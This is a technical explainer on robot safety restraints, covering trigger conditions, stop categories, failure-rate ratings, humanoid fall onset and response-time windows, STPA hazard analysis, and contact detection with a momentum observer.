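# Defining and testing the trigger conditions for a robot's safety restraint

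## What a robot restraint is and what makes it trip

A safety restraint is any automatic action that limits a robot when something has gone wrong: cutting its power, braking it, capping its speed, lowering it to its knees, or handing it over to a simpler controller. A robot that works near people usually has several. Each restraint needs a trigger condition, which is a measurable event or state that activates it, such as a joint turning faster than its limit or an object standing too close ahead. Robot makers publish these conditions in their manuals, with figures for how reliably the machine responds to them. Engineers have long used such conditions on robot arms bolted to a factory floor, but have much less experience applying them to robots that walk or whose movements come from a controller trained on data.

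### From sensor to safe state

One example is the MiR250 Shelf Carrier, a warehouse robot from the Danish maker Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) that lifts shelves on pins and carries them across the floor. Suppose it is driving without a shelf at 2.07 m/s, the fastest its safety system allows, when a worker steps into its path. Its laser scanners monitor a "protective field" around it, which reaches 2,625 mm ahead at this speed. According to MiR's user guide (2023), any obstacle wider than about 70 mm inside the field makes the robot stop. The drive slows it under control, and spring-applied brakes engage. Once the field has been clear for two seconds, the robot drives on by itself.

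The sensors in this chain are the scanners and the encoders on the drive motors, which measure speed. The decision logic selects the field that matches the speed and checks whether an object is inside it. The actuators are the drives and the brakes. The safe state is the condition to which the restraint should bring the robot, in this case standstill. A fault anywhere in the chain can make the restraint fail. Delay can too, because the robot keeps moving while the signal passes along the chain and the brakes take hold.

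The field sizes allow for that distance. On a laboratory floor, a new robot without a shelf took 2,410 mm to stop from 2.07 m/s and 135 mm from 0.3 m/s. In all six forward speed bands, the field is 215 mm longer than the stopping distance MiR measured at the band's top speed. MiR does not guarantee these distances elsewhere, since wear, load and flooring change them.

Each activation of a restraint is a trip. A missed trip is a loss of control in which the restraint did not activate, or activated too late to help. Loss of control is meant broadly here and includes any case where a robot will hit someone unless something intervenes, even if its software is running as designed. The warehouse robot can miss a trip in both ways. If a worker steps out one metre in front of it while it is moving at full speed, the worker is already well inside its stopping distance, so the robot will hit them even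 if its scanners work perfectly. MiR also warns in *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a manual page for another model, that the protective fields do not account for feet, so the robot may drive over them. The company's remedy is to inform staff of the risk and have them wear safety shoes.

A trip is false if the robot was not losing control and no hazard was present. Counting false trips requires a list of hazards, because it can be hard to decide whether a trip meets that definition. For example, if a shelf sits wrongly on the Shelf Carrier's pins, its legs stick out into the protective field and stop the robot as soon as it starts to move. The badly seated load is itself a hazard, and MiR lists unexpected shelf legs among the events that should stop the robot, but a warehouse manager might count the stop as false because nobody was in danger of being hit.

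Manuals and standards also use the term "interlock" for a device or piece of logic that prevents or stops hazardous motion whenever a stated condition holds. An interlock overlaps with the restraint, but it can act before anything moves. On the Shelf Carrier, two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) keep power from the lifting mechanism unless the pins can safely change position.

### Protective stops, emergency stops and stop categories

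A protective stop starts automatically when a safeguard, such as a scanner or a light curtain, detects its condition. An emergency stop starts only after a person has noticed the danger, reached a button and pressed it. For this reason, the *Safety Functions Table* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light robot arms, rules out the emergency stop as a safeguard. There is also a mechanical reason, since MiR warns in *Types of stop* that a button may fail in a real emergency if people have used it too often.

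The labels in manuals do not always show what caused a stop. Doosan Robotics, a Korean maker of robot arms, writes "Emergency Stop is engaged" for stops that its robots start by themselves. MiR's robots enter a protective stop after every start-up and whenever someone turns the key between manual and automatic mode. A log of such a robot's protective stops therefore includes stops that no danger caused, and anyone who wants a false-trip figure from it has to sort the entries by cause.

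The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which describe how a machine comes to rest. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains them for a robot arm. In a category 0 stop, power goes off at once. Every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. The Shelf Carrier stops this way when it exceeds its speed limit, which can happen on a steep slope or after a hardware error. In a category 1 stop, the robot keeps its power while it slows down along the planned path, and loses it once it has stopped. The red button on a Universal Robots arm triggers this kind of stop. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterwards and the safety system checks that the robot stays where it is. A light curtain wired to the same arm typically triggers a category 2 stop, so work can resume quickly once the person has left.

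The Korean manufacturer Rainbow Robotics advises against category 0 stops unless they are unavoidable, because they wear the joint brakes. Its *Stop Category* explains that category 0 and category 1 stops both require a restart. A category 2 stop avoids the restart but leaves the motor powered next to a person, which is why it is monitored.

Stops with the same name can belong to different categories. The emergency stop is category 0 on the Shelf Carrier and category 1 on a Universal Robots arm. Detecting a person triggers a category 1 stop on the Shelf Carrier and a category 2 stop on the arm. A specification that calls for an "emergency stop" should therefore also give the category, because the name alone doesn't define how the robot brakes.

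### Reading a trigger table

Manufacturers list their trigger conditions in tables, and Doosan's is among the clearer ones. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Monitoring Function* covers eleven quantities that the robot monitors itself, and the company's *Safety-rated Stop Function* adds the two stops triggered from outside, by a button or a protective device. Together they give the following trigger conditions for Doosan's A-series arms.

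| Safety function | Triggering event | Resulting stop | PFHd (per hour) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses an emergency stop switch | STO or SS1 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e, Cat. 4; SIL 3 |
| Protective stop | A connected protective device activates | STO, SS1 or SS2 | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
| Safe operating stop | An axis moves beyond a certain angle during standstill | STO | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
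| Joint angle limit | An axis angle exceeds its limit | STO, SS1 or SS2 | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
| Joint speed limit | An axis speed exceeds its limit | STO, SS1 or SS2 | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
| Joint torque limit | The torque on an axis exceeds its limit | STO | 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
| Collision detection | The torque on an axis exceeds the limit for the chosen sensitivity | STO, SS1, SS2 or RS1 | 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
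| Position limit | The tool or the arm violates its permitted space | STO, SS1 or SS2 | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
| Tool orientation limit | The tool points too far from its set direction inside a zone | STO, SS1 or SS2 | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
| Tool speed limit | The tool's speed exceeds its limit | STO, SS1 or SS2 | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
| Tool force limit | The external force on the tool exceeds its limit | STO, SS1, SS2 or RS1 | 3.94 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
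| Momentum limit | The robot's momentum exceeds its limit | STO, SS1 or SS2 | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |
| Power limit | The robot's mechanical power exceeds its limit | STO, SS1 or SS2 | 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ | PL d, Cat. 3; SIL 2 |

The first column names the function, and the second gives its trigger condition. Nearly all the monitored conditions are met when a measured quantity passes a trip limit, which the user sets in the robot's safety menu. Doosan warns that the robot only begins to stop at this limit, so its final position, or the force on it, may differ from the configured value. A boundary drawn exactly where a person stands is therefore too close to the person, because the robot may cross it before stopping.

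The third column gives the robot's reaction, which Doosan splits between two headings, "intended action" and "intended result". STO (safe torque off), SS1 and SS2 (safe stop 1 and 2) correspond to stop categories 0, 1 and 2. Doosan offers another mode, RS1, only for collisions and excess force on the tool. Where the table lists several modes, the user picks one.

PFHd is the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that leaves the safety function unable to do its job. At 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a failure would occur on average every 2.5 million hours, or about 290 years of continuous running. A fleet of a thousand arms working around the clock would have three or four a year. Most would hurt nobody, since harm also requires the triggering event to occur while the function is out of action. The rate varies by machine. In the P-series edition of Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*,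 the protective stop has a rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷, less than half the A-series value.

The last column rates the function on two scales. The performance level (PL), from ISO 13849-1, runs from a to e, with e the most reliable. The safety integrity level (SIL) in the table comes from IEC 62061, and higher numbers are better. ELE Times reports that PL d and SIL 2 both require a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Twelve of Doosan's thirteen functions fall in that range, while the emergency stop has a lower rate and is rated PL e and SIL 3. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists a less reliable function, an ordinary stop button, at 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and PL b.

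However, a low rate does not guarantee a high level. MiR lists an emergency stop at 5.54 × 10⁻⁸, well below the PL d band, but still rates it PL d. Two of its speed checks have the same rate, 2.82 × 10⁻⁷, and the same architecture, but one is rated PL c and the other PL d. The level depends partly on the architecture, abbreviated in the table as "Cat." and unrelated to stop categories. In a category 3 architecture, no single fault can disable the safety function. Universal Robots achieves this with two channels that monitor each other.

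None of these ratings covers the choice of triggering event. MiR's person detection is rated PL d, with 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, but it does not protect feet. The rating measures how rarely the function fails to meet its specification, and the specification does not include feet. The figure also excludes false trips, because an unnecessary stop is not a dangerous failure. A buyer therefore cannot determine from PL and SIL alone how often a robot will halt the line or which accidents it is designed to prevent.

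### Why fixed arms made the problem look easy

The main safety standard for industrial arms, ISO 10218-1, had its first major revision since 2011 in February 2025. Nelson Shea (2025), global compliance officer of Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition required "just a few safety functions" and the new one requires more than 20. Her company's *Safety FAQ* instead gives 4 named functions for the old edition and 15 for the new. The two counts presumably divide the functions differently, but the list has grown several times over by either count. The contents page of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) includes limits on stopping time and stopping distance, monitoring of standstill, and an interlock against unintended restart.

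Whichever limit is violated, the robot nearly always responds by stopping. When a Universal Robots arm exceeds any safety limit or detects a fault, it goes to its safe state through a category 1 or category 0 stop. If an arm is bolted to the floor and its brakes can hold its weight, stopping works for almost any fault, so the designer only needs to know that some quantity has left its normal range, not what has gone wrong. A designer who is unsure where to set a limit can make it tighter and accept some lost production. Even some arms are exceptions. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, guidance from the US workplace-safety agency, mentions hydraulic arms that lose pressure and drop on a worker.

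The standard mostly covers these favourable cases. Its scope, set out in CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European edition, excludes robots in places open to the public and hazards from the mobility of arms mounted on mobile platforms. It gives little guidance on machines that fall over when their power goes off, where stopping can cause an accident.

Specifying any trigger involves three tasks: choosing the condition, keeping false trips tolerable, and verifying that the trigger fires in time. These tasks can conflict. To dock at a charging station, a Shelf Carrier has to drive right up to an object that would trip its protective field, so MiR mutes the field (switches it off) during docking. MiR substitutes a cruder condition, which trips the robot if either drive wheel exceeds 0.3 m/s. This prevents the false trips at the dock, but the robot no longer stops for a person standing there, and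 MiR requires the site to mark the area and warn people to keep out. To verify the trigger, the engineer who commissions the robot follows MiR's *Test braking distance*, changing the robot's settings and repeating the brake test until the robot stops in time in every test.

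## Deciding when loss of control begins

The brake test for the warehouse robot works because everyone agrees that timing starts when an obstacle enters the protective field. When a humanoid stumbles, the start of loss of control is harder to identify. The robot leans, swings an arm and takes an extra step, and then it either recovers or falls. Two engineers watching the recording could disagree by half a second about when it lost control. Until they agree on a moment, they cannot test a trigger, because they cannot say whether it fired too early or too late.

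The choice also affects published results. Designers of fall predictors report the lead time, the interval between the alarm and the fall. Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025), in *Standing Tall*, count a robot as fallen when its centre of mass drops below 10 percent of its initial height. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, count it as fallen when any part other than its feet touches the ground. Such contact normally happens earlier in the same fall, so the same alarm has a longer lead time under the height rule than under the contact rule.

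### An unstable posture is not yet a fall

In *A Survey on Control of Humanoid Fall Over*, Subburaman, Kanoulas and colleagues write that a humanoid that has lost its balance is not necessarily falling, although many people mistakenly assume it is. They divide a humanoid's possible states into three regions, where a state covers both its posture and how fast each part is moving.

- Stable: a robot that starts in this region stays in it.
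- Unstable: the robot is off balance, but active control can bring it back to the stable region.
- Fall-over: no active control can bring the robot back, and it keeps moving until it hits the ground or a fixed structure.

The size of the unstable region depends on how the robot can recover its balance. It can recover from some states by shifting its centre of gravity, and from more by using the whole body's angular momentum, for instance by swinging its arms and trunk. A moderate push moves the robot from the stable region into the unstable one, where either strategy may prevent a fall. The robot falls only if a push puts it in a state from which no strategy can recover it.

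The usual measures of balance do not locate that outer boundary. By one measure, a robot becomes unstable when its centre of pressure, the point under the feet where the ground's reaction force acts, reaches the edge of the area its feet enclose. But Subburaman and colleagues note that people often violate this criterion in ordinary walking, as they push off with the toes and swing the leg forward. A trigger built on it could activate at every step. The capture point, the spot where the robot would have to step to come to a complete halt, better distinguishes ordinary walking from an impending fall. If it lies beyond the reach of the feet, the robot will probably fall. But according to the survey, none of these measures is sufficient to predict a fall in general.

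A robot can lose its balance and recover without falling. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers disturbed a humanoid while it walked and ran, and it continued or resumed its commanded motion in all 20 trials they could evaluate. In four of those trials, it fell completely and got up before resuming. A restraint triggered by instability would have interrupted the other 16 unnecessarily. Whether the four falls count as harm depends on what the robot might have landed on.

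Ideally, an engineer would compute the viability kernel, the complete set of states that do not lead to a fall, and trigger the restraint whenever the robot left it. This takes too much computation for a humanoid, so engineers need a more practical definition of loss of control.

### Four ways to date the start

The simplest way to define loss of control is as the crossing of a safety limit, such as the head touching the ground or the trunk tilting past a set angle. Engineers can then read the same start time from a log. However, the limit is hard to place, because one set at the point of harm leaves no time to act, and the robot often crosses an earlier one and recovers. Ju and colleagues, who train humanoids to do flips, end a training run when the robot strays too far from the motion it is copying. They chose not to use that limit to define failure, because robots often survive such deviations.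 Subburaman and colleagues describe an earlier method that set a threshold on body angle. It caught every fall, but its precision dropped from 0.75 in simulation to 0.54 in experiments, so nearly half of its alarms on the real robot were false.

A stricter definition says that loss of control begins when the robot leaves the states from which its own controller can recover. From then on, the robot will break the stated limit if left to that controller. Engineers can measure how close a robot is to this point by pushing it. Prabhakaran and colleagues worked with Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 m tall, whose standing controller withstands a sudden shove of up to 207.4 newtons but only 28.8 newtons if the force builds up gradually. A push of 100 newtons can therefore start a fall or leave the robot standing, depending on how suddenly it is applied.

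The point at which loss of control begins depends on the controller, so a software update can change it. It also depends on what would have happened without help, which cannot be observed once a restraint has worked. In hardware trials, the team protected Digit by switching to a recovery controller at every predicted fall, so they could not determine how many alarms were false. Simulation avoids this problem because a program can rerun the same state with and without the restraint.

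Chance blurs the date further. From nearly the same posture, a robot may fall on one run and recover on the next, so Ju and colleagues work with a probability:

V = P(no fall within the next H control steps, given the current state and controller)

At 50 steps a second and H = 50, V is the chance that the robot stays up for one more second. Onset is the moment when V drops to a chosen value. For front flips that value was 0.2, which kept false alarms to at most 1 percent of stable test runs.

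In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the change from recoverable to falling too gradual to assign a precise time. To train their fall predictor, they labelled the first two-thirds of each recorded fall as safe and the last 100 ms before impact as falling, and ignored everything between. In a three-second recording, that leaves 900 ms unlabelled. Onset probably lies in that gap, so the predictor's accuracy on the labelled parts is weak evidence of how well it recognises onset.

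Loss of control can also be defined in terms of the restraint instead of the controller. Control is then lost when the robot leaves the states from which the restraint can still succeed, and the last of those states it passes through is the last recoverable state. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) maps the states from which a balancing controller can bring a Unitree G1 humanoid back to a still, upright stance within three seconds. A related quantity, stoppability, is the probability that a fallback controller started now reaches its safe state. This definition gives the engineer a deadline for starting the restraint. The deadline differs between restraints, so it may be too late for one but not for another. Under the heaviest disturbances that Ju and colleagues applied, the flip controller completed only 15 percent of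 flips, while a controller trained to abandon the flip and land on its feet succeeded in 62 percent of cases, and one trained to fall without hitting the head succeeded in 96 percent.

However, knowing which states the restraint can handle does not show whether the robot needs help. A robot in mid-stride may be in a state that its own controller can handle easily but the fallback controller cannot. In Feng and colleagues' simulations with the longest pushes, the robot fell in 12.2 percent of trials without the monitor, and the monitor tripped in 20.2 percent. Since the monitor predicted every eventual fall, about two in five of its trips must have interrupted robots that would have stayed up. Those trips were false if loss of control is defined by what the walking controller can handle, but many may have been correct if it is defined by what the restraint can handle, because waiting could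 have put the robot beyond rescue. The monitor cut falls to 8.9 percent of trials. When sensor noise and blackouts impaired the walking controller, the monitor cut falls from 47.8 to 20.8 percent but tripped in 95 percent of trials.

Finally, loss of control can be defined as the point when a human observer would take over. This works even where nobody can write down a limit, such as when a learned policy starts to fumble a task, and annotators can mark the moment on video. But observers disagree, miss what isn't visible, and react late. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Their robot, MammoBot, uses two arms to hold up patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. The patient and radiographer can both halt it, by voice or through the operator's controls, but a patient will encounter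 it only about once every three years and cannot be expected to judge what is normal. The team therefore added requirements that reduce reliance on people acting at the right time.

An observer's judgement is useful for checking onset times found by other methods, but it varies too much to set a deadline in milliseconds. A specification that sets such a deadline needs a stated limit, the onset time that follows from that limit, and the last moment at which the chosen restraint still works.

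### The window for the trigger

Call the onset O. Call U the moment harm becomes unavoidable, meaning the latest time by which the restraint must be in full effect. The response time R covers sensing, deciding and stopping. (Prabhakaran and colleagues use "response time" more narrowly, for the interval between a push and the prediction of a fall.) If the trigger condition becomes true at time C, the restraint is in full effect at C + R. To prevent the harm, C + R must be no later than U. To avoid a false trip, C must be no earlier than O. Together:

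O ≤ C ≤ U − R

Such a C exists only if U − O is at least R, that is, if the time between onset and unavoidable harm is at least as long as the response time.

This example takes most of its figures from Digit's simulated falls. On average, the predictor raised its alarm 420 ms after the push began and 1,170 ms before the robot was down, so the fall ended at 1,590 ms. These averages mix sudden and gradual pushes, but the example treats them as describing one sudden shove, too strong for the standing controller, so that loss of control begins at 0 ms. The predictor takes a reading every 25 ms and needs about 5 ms to compute, so the example allows 30 ms for sensing and deciding. The table adds three hypothetical restraints with assumed durations. It also assumes that kneeling helps only if the robot is on its knees within 1,000 ms, before it has tipped too far.

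| Restraint | Full effect needed by (U) | Response time (R) | Latest time for the condition (U − R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the arms to brace | 1,590 ms | 30 + 200 = 230 ms | 1,360 ms |
| Fast kneel | 1,000 ms | 30 + 700 = 730 ms | 270 ms |
| Slow kneel | 1,000 ms | 30 + 1,500 = 1,530 ms | 530 ms before the push |

An alarm at 420 ms means that the condition became true at about 390 ms. That leaves 970 ms to spare for bracing but is 120 ms too late for the fast kneel, whose window runs from 0 to 270 ms. A quicker predictor could still trigger the fast kneel in time. No predictor that triggers at or after onset can make the slow kneel work, because the restraint needs 1,530 ms and unavoidable harm comes only 1,000 ms after onset. The trigger would have to respond to something before the push, such as a person coming within arm's reach. Most people who approach a robot do not shove it,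 so most of those trips would be false. The designer can accept the false trips, speed up the kneel, or settle for bracing.

A real specification would also need the spread of these times, because an average doesn't describe the fastest falls. In simulation, Ju and colleagues' predictor gave a mean warning of 416 ms but detected only 91.7 percent of falls, so about one in twelve came without a usable alarm. The older methods that Subburaman and colleagues (2023) surveyed had lead times of only 11 to 100 ms, too short even for the bracing movement in the table.

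Designers can get earlier warning of a fall by accepting more false alarms. When Meng and colleagues labelled the last 400 ms before impact as falling instead of the last 100 ms, their predictor's lead time rose from 290 to 700 ms, and the share of stable readings it mistook for a fall rose from 0.04 to 0.16 percent. When they labelled the whole last third of each recording as falling and ignored no readings, lead time reached 1,220 ms, but 4.1 percent of stable readings raised an alarm. The predictor takes 50 readings a second, so even at 0.16 percent, almost five readings a minute would raise a false alarm. Several of these readings may belong to one trip of the restraint, but the rate would still be hard to tolerate if each trip threw the robot to the ground.

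False trips can also create danger. In *2.6 Handling change during operation*, Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues report on a factory robot that shared its workspace with people. The most dangerous situations they observed occurred during and after emergency states caused by conservative safety rules, mostly when someone had entered the workspace harmlessly. For example, the robot might stop while holding a load where a person could be standing. They concluded that the rules were restrictive enough to prevent injury. However, a robot that can drop its load or fall over has less margin for unnecessary stops.

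This is a reason to match the restraint to the strength of the evidence. An early, uncertain warning can justify slowing down, but the robot should fall deliberately only when nothing milder will work. Ju and colleagues' controller follows this order. The robot continues a flip while that looks viable, then tries to land on its feet, and protects its head in a fall only if the landing looks hopeless too. In simulation, this reduced head contact from 27.7 to 1.6 percent of attempts, while completed flips dropped only from 62.1 to 59.6 percent.

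### From hazards to trigger conditions

Falling is the most obvious way a humanoid can cause harm, and other harms are easier to overlook. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) cites a security robot that drove into a toddler at a Silicon Valley shopping centre in 2016. The child had fallen to the ground, and the robot failed to detect him. Measuring the robot's balance would not have revealed the problem. Engineers use hazard analysis to identify such events before they happen.

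One widely used method is STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its four steps. Analysts define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, diagram who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur. A control action is a command, such as "step forward" or "cut the power". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that a control action is unsafe only in a particular context. For example, cutting the power suits an arm bolted to the floor but may topple a humanoid standing on one leg.

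MammoBot's release command makes a good worked example. After the last X-ray the arms go slack, and within a few seconds the support team takes hold of the patient. The loss to prevent is an injury to the patient, and the hazard is that nothing supports the patient's upper body. STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which for the release gives:

- Not given: a patient who is in pain or about to faint remains held in position.
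- Given in the wrong context: the arms go slack during an X-ray, while nobody else is in reach.
- Given at the wrong time: the arms go slack a few seconds before a carer has hold of the patient.
- Applied for the wrong duration: the arms stiffen again too soon, while the patient is still moving out of them.

In the process model that Stefanakos and colleagues drew up before their hazard analysis, the robot may release the patient once the required checks show that no adjustments or repeat images are pending. Those checks can be complete while the carer is still crossing the room. If the robot releases the patient then, a few seconds early, the patient can fall even though the sensors are working, the software is following its specification, and the radiographer gave the command in the correct order. A search for broken components would not find this hazard. The team reports that many of the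 hazards it identified were of this kind, arising from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states.

The next step is to turn the hazard into the constraint that the arms must not go slack while carrying the patient's weight. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes how analysts derive constraints on a controller from unsafe actions, including those that come too early or too late. To serve as a trigger condition, the constraint needs a quantity the robot can measure. MammoBot has a force sensor at each wrist, so the condition could be "someone has commanded a release, and the load on either wrist exceeds a set number of newtons". The restraint keeps the arms stiff and alerts the radiographer. Loss of control would begin when the arms started to slacken under a load above that limit.

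Masson describes a general way to set such a condition. States that break the constraint are catastrophic, and the monitor intervenes in a band of warning states between these and the safe states. For instance, to keep a platform below a maximum speed, the monitor brakes the platform at a somewhat lower speed. The width of the band depends on how much the speed could rise, in the worst case, while the monitor detects the problem and reacts, which applies the timing rule to speed.

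*Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, which uses the robotic walking frame MammoBot as its example, sets out when a safety margin exists and proposes an alternative for when it does not. If MammoBot's arms slacken almost at once, there is next to no time between onset and harm, so a restraint that waited for onset would always be late. The condition must therefore act as an interlock, blocking the command before the arms respond. It will produce some false trips, for example when the carer already has a firm grip but part of the patient's weight still rests on the robot.

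A full analysis identifies far more unsafe actions than anyone can build triggers for. In *Building Safer Robots*, Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012) rank hazards by severity and likely frequency, and write safety requirements for those in the two highest of four risk classes. They assign the classes by judgement and experience, and warn that frequencies become much harder to estimate as the robot's surroundings become more complex. A rare but serious hazard can therefore lack a trigger because somebody underestimated its frequency.

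The same four questions apply to the restraint's own action. Holding the robot's arms stiff protects a patient whom nobody else is supporting, but harms one who has fainted and needs to be lowered quickly. Masson cites a study of human-robot accidents in which most victims were crushed against an object. Shutting the robot down in that position keeps the person trapped, so the trigger condition also has to distinguish a person in the robot's path from one it has already pinned.

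## Choosing which signals to measure

MammoBot's trigger was easy to tie to a measurement because the robot already has force sensors at its wrists. Other hazards are harder to measure. No instrument directly measures whether a robot is about to fall or kick someone, so engineers have to pick quantities that change when such an event begins. These quantities describe the robot's own body, its surroundings, or the health of its control system.

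The table lists twelve common candidates in that order. Tracking error is the gap between the position the controller commanded and the position the robot reached. A heartbeat is a message that one computer sends at fixed intervals so that another can react if the messages stop. Sensor data are stale when they are older than the controller can safely use.

| Signal | What it detects | How early | Usual cause of false trips | Blind spot |
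|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A joint, wheel or tool moving too fast | Often before contact | Brief peaks in fast, intended motion | Harmful motion at a permitted speed |
| Joint position | A joint leaving its permitted range | Before contact, if the limit leaves room to brake | A limit too close to the normal path | A person inside the permitted range |
| Tracking error | A blocked, overloaded or failing joint | Soon after the disturbance | Heavy loads, abrupt commands | A wrong command that the robot follows exactly |
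| Motor torque | Contact, overload or a jam | Milliseconds after contact | Friction, an unexpected payload | Light contact |
| Body tilt | Loss of balance | A fraction of a second before impact | Bending, leaning, sensor noise | A robot that sinks straight down |
| Foot contact | A missed step or loss of support | As the foot fails to land or lifts off | Running, jumping, hanging from a hoist | A loaded foot on ground that is about to give way |
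| Distance to people | Someone approaching | Up to seconds before contact | Passers-by, objects mistaken for people | Hidden people and low body parts |
| Zone entry | Someone or something crossing a boundary | Before contact | Harmless or permitted entry | A person who was already inside |
| Contact force | Pressure on a surface fitted with sensors | At contact | Contact that the task requires | Surfaces without sensors |
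| Missed heartbeat | A crashed computer or broken link | One timeout after the failure | Short network delays | A running program that sends wrong commands |
| Stale sensor data | Late or frozen measurements | One timeout after the last good reading | Occasional lost messages | Fresh measurements that are wrong |
| Low battery | Approaching loss of power | Usually minutes ahead | Voltage dips during hard movements | A sudden disconnection |

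Signals from the robot's body don't show whether anyone is nearby. If a humanoid swings its leg exactly as planned, its speed, tracking error and tilt all look normal, even with a child standing in the way. When the robot is moving correctly, only distance and zone entry can give warning before the leg reaches someone who has walked into its path.

Distance works well as a trigger for warehouse robots, which rarely need to touch anything on their way, but less well for humanoids. Melonee Wise, chief product officer of Digit's maker Agility Robotics, said in a talk covered by Tech Briefs (2025) that a humanoid's value lies in touching things, so it cannot treat every nearby object as a reason to stop. The trigger therefore has to distinguish people from objects, which a scanner that measures only distance cannot do. Even a perfect person detector would trigger the restraint whenever a worker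 came close to hand the robot a box.

Robots measure body tilt with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a small package of accelerometers and gyroscopes whose readings are often noisy. *HuB* (2025), a study of humanoids that learn extreme balancing poses, describes how noisy readings make the controller's output jitter, which can start a feedback loop of growing instability. A trigger that reads the same IMU gets the same noisy readings when the trigger is most needed.

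Measuring tilt also fails to detect a fall in which the robot's knees give way while its trunk stays upright. Measuring height as well can detect such a fall. LocoMuJoCo's *Unitree H1*, a simulated humanoid, checks for falls using the height of the centre of mass as well as the orientation of the body and the back joint. A height check can also trip falsely, because a robot lowers its centre of mass when it squats to lift a box.

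Some movements, such as flips, would trip a fixed tilt limit even when they succeed. In October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). To detect a failure in such a movement, the trigger has to compare the body's rotation with the rotation planned for that instant.

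Battery charge matters far more on a humanoid than on an arm bolted in place. The *H1 User Manual* from the distributor MYBOTSHOP warns that the H1 falls if either of its two batteries runs out. The trigger must therefore monitor each battery separately, since an average could hide an empty one. It must also act while the robot still has enough charge to sit down.

Heartbeats and data age give clear-cut conditions because a message either arrived within 20 ms or it did not. However, these checks show only that programs are running and data are flowing. MYBOTSHOP warns that starting external control software before the H1 has confirmed its developer mode can cause conflicting commands. Every heartbeat could be on time while two programs commanded the same leg to move in different directions. A separate check that only one program is in command would cover this case. Learned policies offer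 further signals from inside the controller, such as how uncertain the policy's outputs are, but these signals have their own problems.

### Detecting contact without a force sensor

A robot's arm or leg can hit someone with any part of its surface, and covering all of it with touch sensors is costly and adds fragile hardware. Most robots already measure their joint angles and motor currents, and engineers can estimate contact from those. The standard method is the momentum observer. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) reviews it alongside its alternatives. Commercial arms from KUKA, Franka Emika and ABB have used methods of this kind.

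The most direct approach would be to calculate each joint's acceleration, work out the torque needed to produce it, and attribute any difference from the motor's torque to contact. But robots usually measure position, and differentiating position twice to get acceleration amplifies the noise. Momentum needs only speed. The observer repeats these steps, typically about a thousand times a second:

1. Multiply each joint's speed by its inertia to get the measured momentum. In an arm with several joints, the inertia depends on the posture, and the joints affect one another.
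2. Calculate the expected momentum, starting from the initial value and adding up the motor torque over time, after allowing for gravity and for the forces that the joints' motion creates.
3. Subtract the expected momentum from the measured momentum and multiply the difference by a gain. The result, called the residual, estimates the external torque on each joint.
4. Include that estimate in the next calculation of expected momentum. Without this step the residual would keep growing for as long as the contact lasted.
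5. Trip if the residual on any joint exceeds its limit in either direction.

In symbols:

r(t) = K · [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ − β + r) ds ]

Here r is the residual, K the gain, p the measured momentum, τ the motor torque, and β the correction for gravity and motion. If the model of the robot is exact, the residual approaches the true external torque, closing 63 percent of the gap in one time constant, 1/K seconds. A gain of 100 per second gives a time constant of 10 ms.

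In this example, a single joint turns about a vertical axis, so gravity exerts no torque about it. Its inertia is 2 kg·m², its speed is 1 rad/s, and friction and motor torque are zero. A person's hand then pushes against the motion with 20 N, half a metre from the joint, producing a torque of −10 N·m. The calculation below uses K = 100 per second and a trip limit of 5 N·m.

| Time after contact | Measured momentum (kg·m²/s) | Expected momentum (kg·m²/s) | Residual (N·m) |
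|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 2 ms | 1.980 | 1.998 | −1.8 |
| 7 ms | 1.930 | 1.980 | −5.0 (trip) |
| 20 ms, if nothing stops the joint | 1.800 | 1.886 | −8.6 |

When the observer trips, the joint has slowed by only 3.5 percent, from 1 to 0.965 rad/s. A speed limit would not respond, because the joint is moving more slowly. If the hand pushed with 8 N instead, the residual would level off at 4 N·m, so the observer would not trip however long the contact lasted.

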